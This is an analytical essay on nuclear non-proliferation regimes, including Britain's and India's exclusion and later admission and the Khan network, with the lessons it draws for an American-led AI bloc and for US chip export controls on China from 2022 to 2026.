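A treaty offers every state the same terms, so to win over the first two pairs with a treaty alone, the superpowers would have to give all four states a benefit of 3, at a total cost of 12, even though two of them would have joined for 1. A treaty worth 1 to each state, plus a private deal worth 2 to each of the two harder cases, would cost 8. The private deals are therefore worthwhile if each costs less than 2 to negotiate. Each state in the third pair would need 9 to join, but its membership is worth only 6 to the superpowers, so they do better to leave it out if punishing it costs less than 3.

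Verdier finds all three groups in the history of the treaty. Mexico, Peru, Senegal and Morocco had peaceful relations with their neighbours and ratified quickly, which gave them access to American fuel for research reactors. South Korea needed more persuasion. When it planned to buy a reprocessing plant from France in the 1970s, the United States threatened to stop supplying fuel and equipment for a reactor under construction there, and promised to keep its troops in the country. India asked too much in return for signing. It wanted the nuclear powers to disarm, which would have undermined the nuclear guarantees that kept other states in the treaty.

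To test the model, Verdier examined how soon 157 countries ratified the treaty. In any given year, states in an enduring rivalry with a neighbour ratified at a rate 41 percent lower than similar states without one. A formal defence guarantee from a superpower raised the rate by 71 percent. Richer and more populous states, which could more easily afford a weapons programme, took longer to join. Latin American members of the Rio Pact, a defence treaty with the United States, were slower than the model predicts, which Verdier cannot readily explain. The number of states that had already joined made no noticeable difference, so there is little evidence that governments joined to conform.

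These results fit the model but do not prove that guarantees caused states to join. The superpowers chose whom to protect, and their allies may have been the states most willing to follow their lead even without a guarantee. Ratification is also an imperfect measure of restraint, since Iraq, Libya, Iran and North Korea all joined and then broke the rules. Verdier also finds that states ratified at half the usual rate between 1977 and 1991, when the suppliers were divided. This is consistent with weaker sanctions making it easier to stay out, but those years largely overlap with the last phase of the Cold War, and the two explanations are hard to separate statistically.

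### Why two enemies enforced the treaty together

The model treats the superpowers as a single player, so it does not explain why two enemies cooperated. The NPT needed somebody to enforce it. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2026) argues that the treaty and the IAEA help by detecting violations, but that neither was designed to punish them or has the power to do so.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine two older explanations of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. In one, the treaty is a grand bargain, which states keep because they prefer a world with few nuclear powers. In the other, it is a cartel, in which the nuclear powers force everyone else to comply. Coe and Vaynman argue that willing compliance and coercion depend on each other. Some states will comply only under coercion, but coercing them is practical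 for the superpowers only if most of the rest comply willingly.

Suppose coercing one determined state costs 4 and its abstention is worth 3 to each superpower. Either superpower would lose 1 by acting alone, but each would gain 1 if they split the cost. Cooperation also protects each from being exploited, since a superpower that restrained its allies while the other let its allies arm would be at a disadvantage.

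Coe and Vaynman trace this cooperation to the trouble that France and China gave their patrons after acquiring nuclear weapons. They support the theory with the record of the treaty's negotiation and a data set on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or comply. They conclude that the regime has substantially reduced proliferation, which earlier studies had not found.

In Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), the historian Leopoldo Nuti accepts that the superpowers cooperated but disputes the explanation. He thinks the Soviet Union's main worry was always Germany, while the United States was responding to the growth of the Soviet arsenal. As long as the United States was safe from a Soviet strike, it could share control of some weapons with its NATO allies to strengthen the alliance. Once it was vulnerable, giving more countries control meant more ways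 for a war to start. On this view, the superpowers cooperated because each could destroy the other, and that condition is harder to reproduce than disappointment with allies.

In Verdier's model, every state would arm if nobody paid or threatened it. Coe and Vaynman are more optimistic about the ordinary member. They describe a willing majority that would rather abstain as long as others do, which is closer to a Stag Hunt. Sweden seems to have reasoned this way. In 1963 its prime minister, Tage Erlander, told the United States that Sweden could develop nuclear weapons quickly but did not want to, and that its decision would depend on whether West Germany acquired them. In Verdier's data, states were somewhat more likely to ratify when their neighbours had, but the effect is barely distinguishable from chance, so it supports this pattern only weakly.

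### Centrifuges and the Khan network

The suppliers could not keep the technology scarce by refusing to sell it. R. Scott Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that states can develop gas centrifuges on their own with modest means. A gas centrifuge is a fast-spinning cylinder that separates the light uranium atoms needed for a chain reaction from the heavier ones. A plant links many of them together and can be small enough to hide. If Kemp is right, export controls can delay a determined state but cannot stop it. However, a state that has centrifuges does not necessarily build a bomb. Japan, Germany, the Netherlands and Brazil all enrich uranium and have no nuclear weapons.

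A state that lacks one part of a weapons programme may be able to get it from another outsider. Braun and Chyba (2004) use the term "proliferation rings" for networks of developing countries that trade nuclear and missile technology among themselves, each supplying what another lacks. Their main example is the trade between Pakistan and North Korea.

Pakistan began its weapons programme in 1972, after losing a war to India and before the Nuclear Suppliers Group existed. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, had worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of the European enrichment company Urenco. He took centrifuge designs home and built up a laboratory that produced highly enriched uranium. Its agents bought the parts from Western firms. By the 1990s Pakistan had centrifuges but needed a missile that could carry a warhead, and it was short of hard currency.

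North Korea had missiles, but in 1994 it had agreed with the United States to stop producing the plutonium it had been using for bombs. It wanted to use uranium instead. According to unnamed Pakistani, South Korean and American officials cited by Braun and Chyba, Pakistan received plans for North Korea's Nodong missile as early as 1993. Pakistan tested its own version, the Ghauri-1, in April 1998, and that year Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending North Korea centrifuge blueprints and components. North Korea denied having an enrichment programme, but in 2010 it showed visiting American scientists a modern enrichment plant.

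Khan and his associates also sold centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya through middlemen and workshops in countries including Malaysia, Turkey and South Africa. In October 2003 Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Libya gave up its weapons programme that December, and Khan confessed on Pakistani television the following February.

Pakistan's nuclear programme started with the rivalry with India, but exclusion affected how Pakistan and its customers obtained what they needed. When the established suppliers refused them, they turned to smuggling and barter, and a state that had built a secret supply chain for itself could sell what passed through it. Verdier's model leaves out this drawback of exclusion. The states in the third row of the table can help other states cheat as well as arm against each other.

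Export controls still matter, although Braun and Chyba warned in 2004 that unchecked proliferation rings would eventually make them irrelevant. North Korea is the only state to have joined the nuclear powers since then. The Khan network also relied on the West more than the idea of a ring suggests, as it used European centrifuge designs and continued to buy from Western companies.

### Sanctions whose successes are hard to see

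Sanctions have a poor record against nuclear programmes that are already under way. Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that this record is misleading because it omits the governments that never started a programme for fear of sanctions.

In a hypothetical case, ten governments are considering a weapons programme. Seven rely on American trade, aid or protection and drop the idea. The other three have little to lose, go ahead, and continue after the United States imposes sanctions. A count of imposed sanctions would show three failures and no successes, although the threat of sanctions stopped seven programmes.

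Miller dates the change to the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that made the threat credible. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. His statistics, which cover countries around the world from 1950 to 2000, show that states dependent on the United States became less likely to pursue nuclear weapons once the sanctions policy was in place. The comparison with earlier years is important because any effect of dependence alone would have been present before the 1970s as well. It still does not fully isolate the effect of the sanctions threat, because states that depended on the United States often had an American security guarantee too, and the treaty was gaining members over the same period.

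Sanctions sometimes stop a nuclear programme that has already begun. Miller's *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation* (2014) finds that this happens when a government depends on the United States and had underestimated how likely sanctions were. Taiwan, which gave up its programme under American pressure, is the clearest example.

The threat of sanctions works less well when the sanctioning state has other priorities. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, the United States needed Pakistan's help. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said his government still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would "set that aside for the time being". The United States gave Pakistan full military aid until 1990. Sanctions also lose force if compliance brings no relief, because a government that expects punishment either way has little reason to give up a weapons programme.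 The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2019) points out that Iraq dismantled its weapons programmes after the Gulf War but remained under severe sanctions, and the United States invaded it in 2003.

### Why most states accepted, and what an AI bloc could copy

People can easily exaggerate how many nuclear powers there would have been without the regime. In 1963 the US Defense Department predicted eight new ones, for a total of twelve (Knox and Squassoni 2021). Six states have since built nuclear weapons, and one of them, South Africa, gave them up. But that took more than four decades, and in that time many more countries became rich and skilled enough to build a bomb. If the technology was as accessible as Kemp suggests, most of those that held back must have done so because their governments decided a bomb was not worth having. Some proposals for an AI coalition borrow from the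 nuclear bargain, so it matters which of the bargain's attractions the coalition would also offer.

The civil benefits were useful mainly for states with little interest in weapons. They were inexpensive for the nuclear powers to provide, and because reactors need fuel and parts for decades, a supplier could withdraw them. An AI bloc could copy this part of the regime most easily, by offering chips, computing time and access to its best models. It would keep the most leverage if the models ran in data centres its members controlled, and much less once it had shipped chips or published a model's parameters. The benefits would also have to be larger, because a country that renounces advanced AI may give up growth as well as military power, whereas one that renounces nuclear weapons can still have a modern economy. In Verdier's terms, the gain from breaking ranks would be high even for states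 with no dangerous rival.

Security guarantees did more for the states that might otherwise have built a bomb. A superpower protected its allies against nuclear attack, so they did not need their own weapons for that purpose. The United States could extend its existing alliances to cover attacks carried out with AI. That would reassure Japan or Poland about their safety, but it would not help if they feared dependence on American companies or an American government that used access to AI as a bargaining tool. Bell (2023) attributes American non-proliferation policy partly to a domestic political consensus, which made American commitments credible over the long term. Allies that doubt an AI guarantee will last beyond the next election have reason to build their own models.

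A treaty that binds a state's rivals can reassure it in a way that no private deal can. Brazil and Argentina stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for decades, then joined in the 1990s. For a similar rule on AI to reassure anyone, each side would need to be able to check on the other, which is harder than with nuclear material. Inspectors can weigh uranium and measure its enrichment. They can also find a very large data centre, but its chips can train a weather model or a weapon, and the finished model can be copied in minutes. In the model above, a higher chance of undetected cheating means that the bloc must offer larger payments or punish more severely, and at some point it would do better to leave more states out.

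Joint enforcement would be the hardest part of the nuclear regime to reproduce for AI. The nuclear cartel included both superpowers, so a state refused by one could not count on the other. The American-led AI grouping is implicitly aimed at the other AI superpower, China. While the United States and China compete for followers, a country refused by one can apply to the other, much as South Korea turned to France for a reprocessing plant when the nuclear suppliers disagreed about what to sell.

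## Britain and India: friendly states shut out and later admitted

Britain after 1946 and India after 1974 are better cases than the Soviet Union for judging the effect of exclusion, because neither was an enemy of the United States. Britain was its closest ally. India was non-aligned and bought Soviet arms, but the United States also gave it aid and sold it reactors. Both countries built much of what the United States denied them and later gained access. This suggests that an excluded state can gain access by developing the technology itself, but the timing points at least as much to a change in what the United States needed.

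### Britain loses its partner

Britain had a serious atomic bomb project before the United States did. In 1941 a government committee concluded that a bomb was feasible and might be ready in two years. The American project soon overtook Britain's, and in July 1942 the minister in charge, Sir John Anderson, warned Winston Churchill that Britain's early work was "a dwindling asset". He wanted to trade it for a share in a joint project while the Americans still had a reason to accept. In August 1943 Churchill and President Roosevelt merged the two projects in the secret Quebec Agreement, under which neither country could use the bomb without the other's consent. A second agreement, in September 1944, extended the cooperation into peacetime.

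The peacetime promise did not bind Roosevelt's successors. He died in April 1945, and when a British representative raised the 1944 paper that June, American officials could not find their copy. In August 1946 Congress passed the Atomic Energy Act, known as the McMahon Act after its Senate sponsor, which cut off allies along with everyone else. According to Andrew Brown, the "restricted data" it protected included civilian as well as military information, and the penalty for passing it on could be death. British scientists still working in the United States lost access to papers they had written days before.

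The arrest of a British physicist for spying had alarmed Congress while it was debating the bill. *What's the Context?* (2022), an article on the British government's history blog, adds that the American military wanted sole control of the weapons and that some Republicans hoped to discredit Roosevelt's secret wartime agreements. American officials also knew that Britain was the country most likely to build a bomb next and saw no advantage in helping it.

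On 8 January 1947 a small committee of British ministers secretly decided to build an atomic bomb. Ministers responsible for spending were absent, and those present knew the country could not afford it. Clement Attlee's government hid a £100 million budget from Parliament so well that Churchill was amazed to discover it when he returned to office in 1951, according to *The Nuclear Certificate*, the introduction to a British Academy collection of cabinet papers. Britain tested its first bomb off the coast of Australia on 3 October 1952.

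### Whether Britain would have built the bomb anyway

Britain probably would have sought its own plutonium even if it had not been shut out. Brown dates the first British contingency plans for making plutonium to September 1945. On 18 December 1945 ministers approved a plant, costing about £20 million, to make enough plutonium for fifteen bombs a year. That was eight months before the McMahon Act and a month after President Truman had promised Britain and Canada "full and effective" cooperation on atomic energy. Ministers may have doubted the promise, but they were not responding to a refusal.

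A more direct test came in 1949, when the United States offered to make some of its bombs available to Britain if Britain curtailed its own programme. Britain would have had nuclear weapons years earlier and at less cost. The government declined because it thought a first-class power should not depend on others for such a weapon. It did offer to limit its programme, though not to end it, in return for American bombs. Opposition in Washington and the arrest of Klaus Fuchs, a British scientist who had spied for the Soviet Union, ended the talks in early 1950.

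Exclusion did influence British ministers in another way. Attlee later explained that in 1947 the North Atlantic Treaty did not yet exist and the United States might have withdrawn into isolation. He lacked a reliable American guarantee, and shared blueprints would not have given him one. In 1946 the foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, told colleagues that Britain must have a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". He was angry about how his American counterpart had just spoken to him. His remark suggests that being treated as a junior partner strengthened the case for independence, though Bevin probably needed little persuading.

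Canada had also taken part in the wartime project, had its own uranium and reactor scientists, and lost access under the McMahon Act, yet it never built a bomb. Canada was less exposed than Britain and had no great-power status to defend, so the comparison is imperfect, but exclusion alone did not push this capable ally into a weapons programme. For Britain, the act mainly made the bomb slower and more expensive to build, because British scientists had to repeat work that some of them had already helped to do.

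### The 1958 agreement

Britain tested an atomic bomb in October 1952, but this was not enough to make the United States resume sharing nuclear secrets soon afterwards. A month after the British test, the United States exploded the first true thermonuclear device, or hydrogen bomb, which made the British weapon look out of date. One member of Congress said that exchanging secrets with Britain would be "trading a horse for a rabbit".

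Britain had already tried bargaining with uranium ore from the Belgian Congo. It held a large stock under a wartime arrangement, and the Americans wanted the ore for their own bombs. In January 1948 Britain gave them access to it and gave up its say over the use of the bomb in return for a limited exchange of technical information. Britain got little in this deal, which suggests how weak its position was while the United States felt secure.

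American policy began to change as Soviet weapons improved. After the Soviet Union tested a more powerful bomb in August 1953, President Eisenhower told Congress that the McMahon Act was obsolete. Congress relaxed it slightly in 1954, allowing the United States to tell Britain enough about American bombs for British aircraft to carry them. In 1956 Eisenhower agreed to share submarine reactor technology but had to withdraw the offer when Congress's atomic energy committee objected.

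The decisive events took place within a few weeks in the autumn of 1957. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October. Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower on 10 October proposing that the two countries pool their resources, and flew to Washington later that month. Eisenhower promised to ask Congress to change the law. A New York Times report from the time, preserved in the New Zealand newspaper archive Papers Past, credited the decision partly to "the indirect assistance of the Soviet sputnik". Britain's earlier hydrogen bomb tests that year had fallen short, and its first success came on 8 November, after Eisenhower's promise.

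The test cannot therefore have caused Eisenhower's change of policy, though he knew the British were close. The test mattered more in Congress, which did not want to share weapons information with every ally. Senators asked whether the new law would encourage other countries to build bombs. The version passed in mid-1958, reproduced in the U.S. Code's *Access to Restricted Data*, let the president share weapons information only with a nation that had made "substantial progress in the development of atomic weapons" and contributed substantially to mutual defence. The exchange also could not pose an unreasonable risk to American security. Only Britain qualified, and the two governments signed their agreement on 3 July 1958. The preamble to that agreement, the UK and US governments' *Cooperation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defense Purposes*, says that both had made substantial progress.

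Britain also had supporters inside the American government. British officials told the historian John Baylis that many American scientists, intelligence officers and politicians thought the McMahon Act was a mistake and worked with them to repeal it. This network cannot explain the timing, since its members had wanted repeal for years, but it meant that both governments had people ready to act when the opportunity came with Sputnik.

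Both sides gained from the exchange. At meetings that August the Americans described nine of their weapon designs and the British seven, and an American report found that some of the British advances would be useful to the United States. One British weapons scientist estimated that his colleagues had gained two years of knowledge. Britain adapted an American warhead for its main hydrogen bomb, which cut the cost of each bomb from £1.2 million to £500,000. It also bought a complete submarine reactor.

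Access was still incomplete. Macmillan told Parliament that July that American law did not allow the transfer of complete weapons or their nuclear components (Hansard, *United Kingdom and USA Atomic Energy*). Britain also lost much of the independence it had built the bomb to secure. In 1960 it chose to buy an American missile, Skybolt, and when the United States cancelled Skybolt in 1962, Britain had to negotiate for another, Polaris. Britain still depends on American missiles, and in 2024 the two governments made their atomic energy agreement indefinite (White House, 2024).

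### India after the 1974 test

Nuclear exporters shut India out after its first nuclear explosion, so exclusion cannot explain why India developed the device. India had made the plutonium in a Canadian-supplied research reactor with heavy water from the United States, and had promised to use both for peaceful purposes. It called the test a peaceful explosion. Canada then ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

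Canadian engineers were helping to build two power reactors in Rajasthan, and the second was unfinished when they left. Indian engineers completed it, and it entered commercial service in 1981. India then built a series of reactors based on the Canadian design. The cut-off was only partial. After American law stopped the supply of fuel for two American-built reactors at Tarapur, the United States agreed in 1982 that France could provide it.

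*A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, Goswami's study for India's Takshashila Institution, describes India as a "determined innovator", a country with strong research and few outside partners. Goswami argues that denial strengthened India by forcing it to master every stage of producing nuclear fuel and power, though foreign help could have reduced the large costs and delays.

India's strength was mostly in knowledge, because it still had little nuclear electricity. In the 1980s the government planned to have 10,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, but it had less than 3,000 by then. By 2008 India was so short of uranium that its reactors were running at around half their capacity. Exclusion from nuclear trade was not the only cause of the shortfall, since Indian planners had set over-optimistic targets even before 1974. But while a country can learn to build a reactor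 without foreign help, that knowledge does not make up for a shortage of uranium ore.

### The supercomputer and the rocket engine

India's best-known success against technology denial was in computing. In the mid-1980s it wanted to buy X-MP supercomputers from the American company Cray. American officials feared India would use them to design nuclear weapons or missiles, so they refused a machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore and allowed only a less powerful model for weather forecasting in Delhi.

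In 1988 the Indian government set up the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing and gave it three years and 300 million rupees to build an alternative. The centre finished its PARAM 8000 in 1991. A Cray got its speed from a few very fast, specially built processors, while PARAM linked 64 cheaper ones and gave each a part of the calculation. In theory, PARAM could perform a billion operations a second, but most programs ran much more slowly because the processors had to wait for one another's results.

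This is a clear case of exclusion starting a programme, as the centre owed its existence largely to the American refusal. It is a weaker case of technological independence, because PARAM's processors were transputers, chips designed for parallel computing, from the British company Inmos. Goswami points out that American firms dominated the market but that the controls were mostly unilateral, so India could turn to suppliers in other countries. The United States relaxed its computer controls repeatedly in the 1990s, but this is weak evidence of PARAM's influence. It relaxed them for many countries, as the Cold War had ended and ordinary processors were catching up with the old supercomputers.

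The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) had more difficulty with its cryogenic engine. These engines burn liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen, kept extremely cold, and get more push from each kilogram of propellant than other chemical engines. India needed one to put heavy communications satellites into high orbits. In 1991 ISRO signed a contract with the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos for engines and the knowledge to make more.

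The United States objected that the deal breached the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among Western suppliers to restrict missile technology, and in May 1992 it imposed two years of sanctions on both organisations. Indian critics replied that cryogenic engines are poorly suited to missiles because they take so long to fuel. They also noted that American and European companies had lost the contract to Glavkosmos. In 1993 Russia, which wanted to cooperate with the United States in space, agreed to supply finished engines but not the knowledge needed to make them.

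The bloc had thus let India buy the goods but not the knowledge to make them. Between 2001 and 2010 India launched six rockets with Russian upper stages, and it paid the European company Arianespace to launch its heavier satellites. India's own cryogenic engine failed on its first flight in April 2010 and succeeded in January 2014, about two decades after Russia withdrew the technology.

Denial delayed India by at most those two decades. ISRO would have needed years to absorb the Russian technology, and in 1994 police disrupted its work by arresting Nambi Narayanan, who led the cryogenic project, on false spying charges. An earlier technology transfer also took nearly two decades. A French company agreed in 1974 to share the technology of its Viking engine, a simpler type. The Indian version passed its first full test in 1985 and first flew in 1993, although it spent part of that time waiting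 for a rocket. Goswami counts India's space programme as a case of denial turning into strength, and India does now sell cheap launches. But its main commercial rocket of that period, the PSLV, used the Indian version of the French engine, so its success owed a good deal to shared foreign technology.

### The suppliers' waiver of 2008

India tested nuclear weapons again in May 1998, and the United States imposed sanctions. The United States later persuaded the Nuclear Suppliers Group to exempt India from its rule that buyers must open all their nuclear facilities to inspection. The group decides by consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand were among the members that resisted until the last days before it approved the waiver on 6 September 2008.

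India separated its civil and military nuclear plants, agreed to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under international inspection, and repeated its voluntary promise not to test nuclear weapons. In return it could buy foreign uranium and reactors without signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty or giving up its weapons. The uranium soon allowed India's reactors to run at higher capacity again. American companies had hoped to sell India reactors but had built none there by 2025, largely because a 2010 Indian law exposed suppliers to claims after an accident.

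Goswami describes the American agreement with India as more or less an admission that denial had failed. This is partly right, since three decades of exclusion had not disarmed India and had no prospect of doing so. But that was just as obvious in 1998, when the United States imposed sanctions on India. By 2005, when President George W. Bush offered the deal, American officials were openly saying they wanted to help India become a major power, and many saw it as a counterweight to China.

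Pakistan had also tested nuclear weapons in 1998 and asked for a similar deal, but the United States refused. The main supply route for the American war in Afghanistan ran through Pakistan, so strategic need did not guarantee admission either. The United States treated the two countries differently partly because it trusted India more, since India had no record of nuclear exports comparable to those of Pakistan's Khan network.

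India's access kept widening. It joined the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2016, 24 years after the American sanctions on ISRO, and the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017. It also applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016, but China led the opposition and India is still not a member. The waiver therefore lets India buy nuclear goods without giving it a say in the group's rules.

### India's short exclusion from the AI bloc

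India was outside the American AI bloc for a much shorter time. In January 2025 a Biden administration rule placed it in the second of three tiers for access to advanced chips. The Trump administration rescinded the rule that May, but India was absent when Pax Silica began in December. The Hindustan Times' *Ushering in Pax Silica* called this odd because India's partners in the Quad (the United States, Japan and Australia) were all involved. In January 2026 the American ambassador said India would receive an invitation, and it joined on 20 February during an AI summit in New Delhi.

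India cannot have gained admission by building up its AI industry within two months. Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, finds that India "fares modestly" in nearly every part of the technology, from chips and servers to cloud services. It has developed its own models, but much of the computing power behind its AI programme comes from Nvidia and Google chips. Its companies rank among the world's top ten suppliers only in more mundane areas, such as switchgear and backup power for data centres.

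India had potential to offer. Mohan (2026), in *India and the United States*, lists its engineers, data and large market, along with a chance to reduce dependence on Chinese mineral processing. Google was already planning to spend $15 billion on an AI centre in Visakhapatnam. Relations with the United States had also improved after a year of disputes over tariffs and Trump's role in the India–Pakistan conflict of May 2025. Roy (2026), in *India joins U.S. ‘Pax Silica’ semiconductor alliance easing tariff and energy tensions*, links the accession to that improvement, and Bloomberg Law's *India Formally Joins US-Led Pact on Supply Chain Security* (2026) also treats India's entry as a sign that the two governments were resetting ties.

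India gained a promise of access to American AI technology and a separate AI partnership with the United States. According to News On AIR's *MEA calls Pax Silica Declaration and India-US AI Opportunity Partnership a milestone* (2026), India's foreign ministry welcomed the prospect of trusted computing power and more secure supplies of minerals. The promise does not oblige the United States to sell India any particular number of chips, and the old limits had ended nine months before India joined. Bhandari expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States, and wants American officials to assure India that they will not withdraw the technology arbitrarily.

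### Whether building a capability buys admission

| Case | What the outsider had built | What the United States wanted from it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, 1952 | Atomic bomb | Little that it lacked | Still excluded |
| Britain, 1958 | Atomic and hydrogen bombs | Help against the Soviet Union, missile bases | Shared weapon designs |
| France, 1960 | Atomic bomb | Loyalty to NATO | No comparable sharing |
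| India, 1998 | Nuclear weapons | An end to testing | Sanctions |
| India, 2008 | Nuclear weapons and power reactors | A counterweight to China, reactor sales | Civil nuclear trade |
| Pakistan, 2008 | Nuclear weapons | Help in Afghanistan | No waiver |
| India, 2026 | A modest AI industry | Engineers, a market, alternatives to China | Joined Pax Silica |

Capability was not enough to gain admission in four of these seven cases, and India's entry into Pax Silica shows that it was not always necessary. In the nuclear trade, India's bomb was the obstacle, because members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty could buy reactors without having built anything. In both countries' nuclear cases, a new American need for a partner fits the dates better than capability does. Britain had an atomic bomb for almost six years before the 1958 agreement, and India had shown that it could make one 34 years before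 its waiver.

This explanation also has a weakness, because almost any admission can look like a response to strategic need in hindsight. The British case is the most convincing because Sputnik was a sudden event that Britain did not cause, and within three weeks of it Eisenhower promised to change the law. The Indian cases are less clear because American worries about China grew slowly, while companies were also lobbying for access to the Indian market.

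Capability mattered most to the terms of admission. Britain had nuclear weapon designs worth trading, so it received designs in return, while Canada, an equally close ally with no bomb, got a narrower agreement. India's nuclear programme allowed it to keep its weapons and exempt some of its reactors from inspection, terms that no weaker applicant could have expected. India had much less to trade in AI and received a general promise.

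The American law of 1958 also shows how an admission rule can encourage the behaviour that a bloc wants to prevent. Congress reserved weapons information for allies that had already made substantial progress on nuclear weapons, which disqualified allies that had held back and gave them a reason to start. The law did not cause France to build its bomb, since France was already well on the way to its first test for reasons of its own.

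## Chip controls on China, 2022–2026

China was already a rival of the United States when the chip controls began in 2022, as the Soviet Union was in 1949. Unlike the Soviet Union, it traded heavily with the countries that excluded it. American companies designed most of the advanced AI chips in Chinese data centres, and China refined most of the rare earths in American motors and missiles. The Chinese government therefore had a large home market to offer its own chipmakers and a chokepoint in rare earths to use against the bloc, both of which Soviet planners lacked.

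### Processors, tools and memory

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the export-control office of the US Commerce Department, began to require licences for selling China the most powerful AI accelerators, chips specialised for training or running AI models. The rule also covered computers containing such chips and the equipment for making them. It applied to every buyer in China, whereas earlier American measures had singled out companies. In 2019, for example, BIS put the Chinese telecommunications and chip company Huawei on its Entity List, which required sellers to get a licence before supplying it with controlled goods.

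Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell just inside the limits. The first rule was based on both a chip's processing power and how fast it exchanges data with other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the result as the H800. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) ended this option by limiting processing performance alone. Nvidia then designed the H20, which calculates far more slowly but has fast memory, so it is still useful for running trained models (inference). The US government stopped H20 sales in April 2025 and agreed that summer to allow them again in return for 15 percent of the revenue.

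The controls on chipmaking tools may matter more in the long run, because a country with the right machines can make its own chips. The most important machine, made only by the Dutch company ASML, uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on silicon. The Dutch government has never let ASML sell one to China. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, has to print such patterns in several passes with older machines, which takes longer and ruins more chips. Japan and the Netherlands added their own controls in 2023, so this part of the policy resembles CoCom, but with very few members. In August 2025 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also ended an arrangement that let a few foreign companies ship American tools to their factories in China without a licence. According to the bureau's *News and Updates*, it intended to grant licences for keeping those factories running,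 but not for expanding or upgrading them.

The United States placed export controls on high-bandwidth memory in December 2024. This memory consists of stacked chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data, and without it an AI accelerator is idle much of the time. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security said in *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) that the wider package was meant to impair China's ability to make advanced chips for weapons and AI.

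Some sellers broke the rules. In February 2026 the American toolmaker Applied Materials agreed to pay a penalty of about $252 million for sending ion implanters to a listed Chinese company through South Korea. These machines fire charged atoms into silicon to change its electrical properties. The penalty was twice the value of the machines and the most the law allowed.

### The rule on overseas data centres

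For several years, Chinese companies that could not buy powerful chips could rent time on them in Malaysia or Singapore. BIS had advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Demand for chips fell in China and rose in neighbouring countries, where companies built data centres to serve Chinese customers.

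BIS released a rule on 16 November 2026 that took effect three days later. It requires a seller to get a licence before shipping advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the seller knows will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The same limit covers companies from Macau and from other countries under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran.

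BIS sets the limit in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies the trillions of operations a chip can perform each second by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H200 performs 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8, or 15,832. The limit is 12 million, which a data centre would exceed with 758 H200s or 223 of the newer B300s, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Sellers must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. If the data centre will not tell them, BIS presumes the sellers know that a customer is, or is owned by, a Chinese company.

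The rule also addresses smuggling and foreign manufacturing. Exporters now need a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some American-linked buyers. Chinese firms that design their own chips find it harder to get foreign factories to make them, because independent packaging companies can no longer certify that a design falls outside the controls. Days after the rule came out, Samsung and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC suspended some deliveries to Chinese customers while they applied for licences, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. The suspension also covered some smartphone chips.

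The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, and its legal basis is open to dispute. BIS maintains that its rules have banned large-scale rental to Chinese companies since 2023, a claim that surprised many of the firms that had been renting to them.

The rule may slow Chinese AI developers more than earlier controls did. *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* (Lin, 2026) reports that Zhipu had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November 2026 but may now have to wait until the first quarter of 2027 or later, though it was already behind schedule. A person familiar with Moonshot, a competitor, said that the gap between its major releases could grow from about six months to more than a year if it lost all its overseas computing. The rule's full effect is still to come, because BIS has given some existing data centres until 17 February 2027 to obtain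 permission.

### Nvidia's H200 and China's import limits

During this tightening, the United States relaxed one important control. In December 2025, after trade talks with China and months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. The H200 was no longer Nvidia's best chip, but its TPP was more than six times that of the H20.

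In January 2026 BIS stopped presuming that it would refuse such sales and began reviewing them case by case. An exporter had to show that the sale would not reduce supply to American customers, that the buyer screened its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States, and chips that passed through the United States on the way incurred a 25 percent tariff, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). The screening was not always convincing. A New York Times investigation found that the listed address of one approved buyer, New Matrix, was an empty building, according to Cybernews' *Nvidia H200 chips approved for Chinese firms linked to sanctioned entities*.

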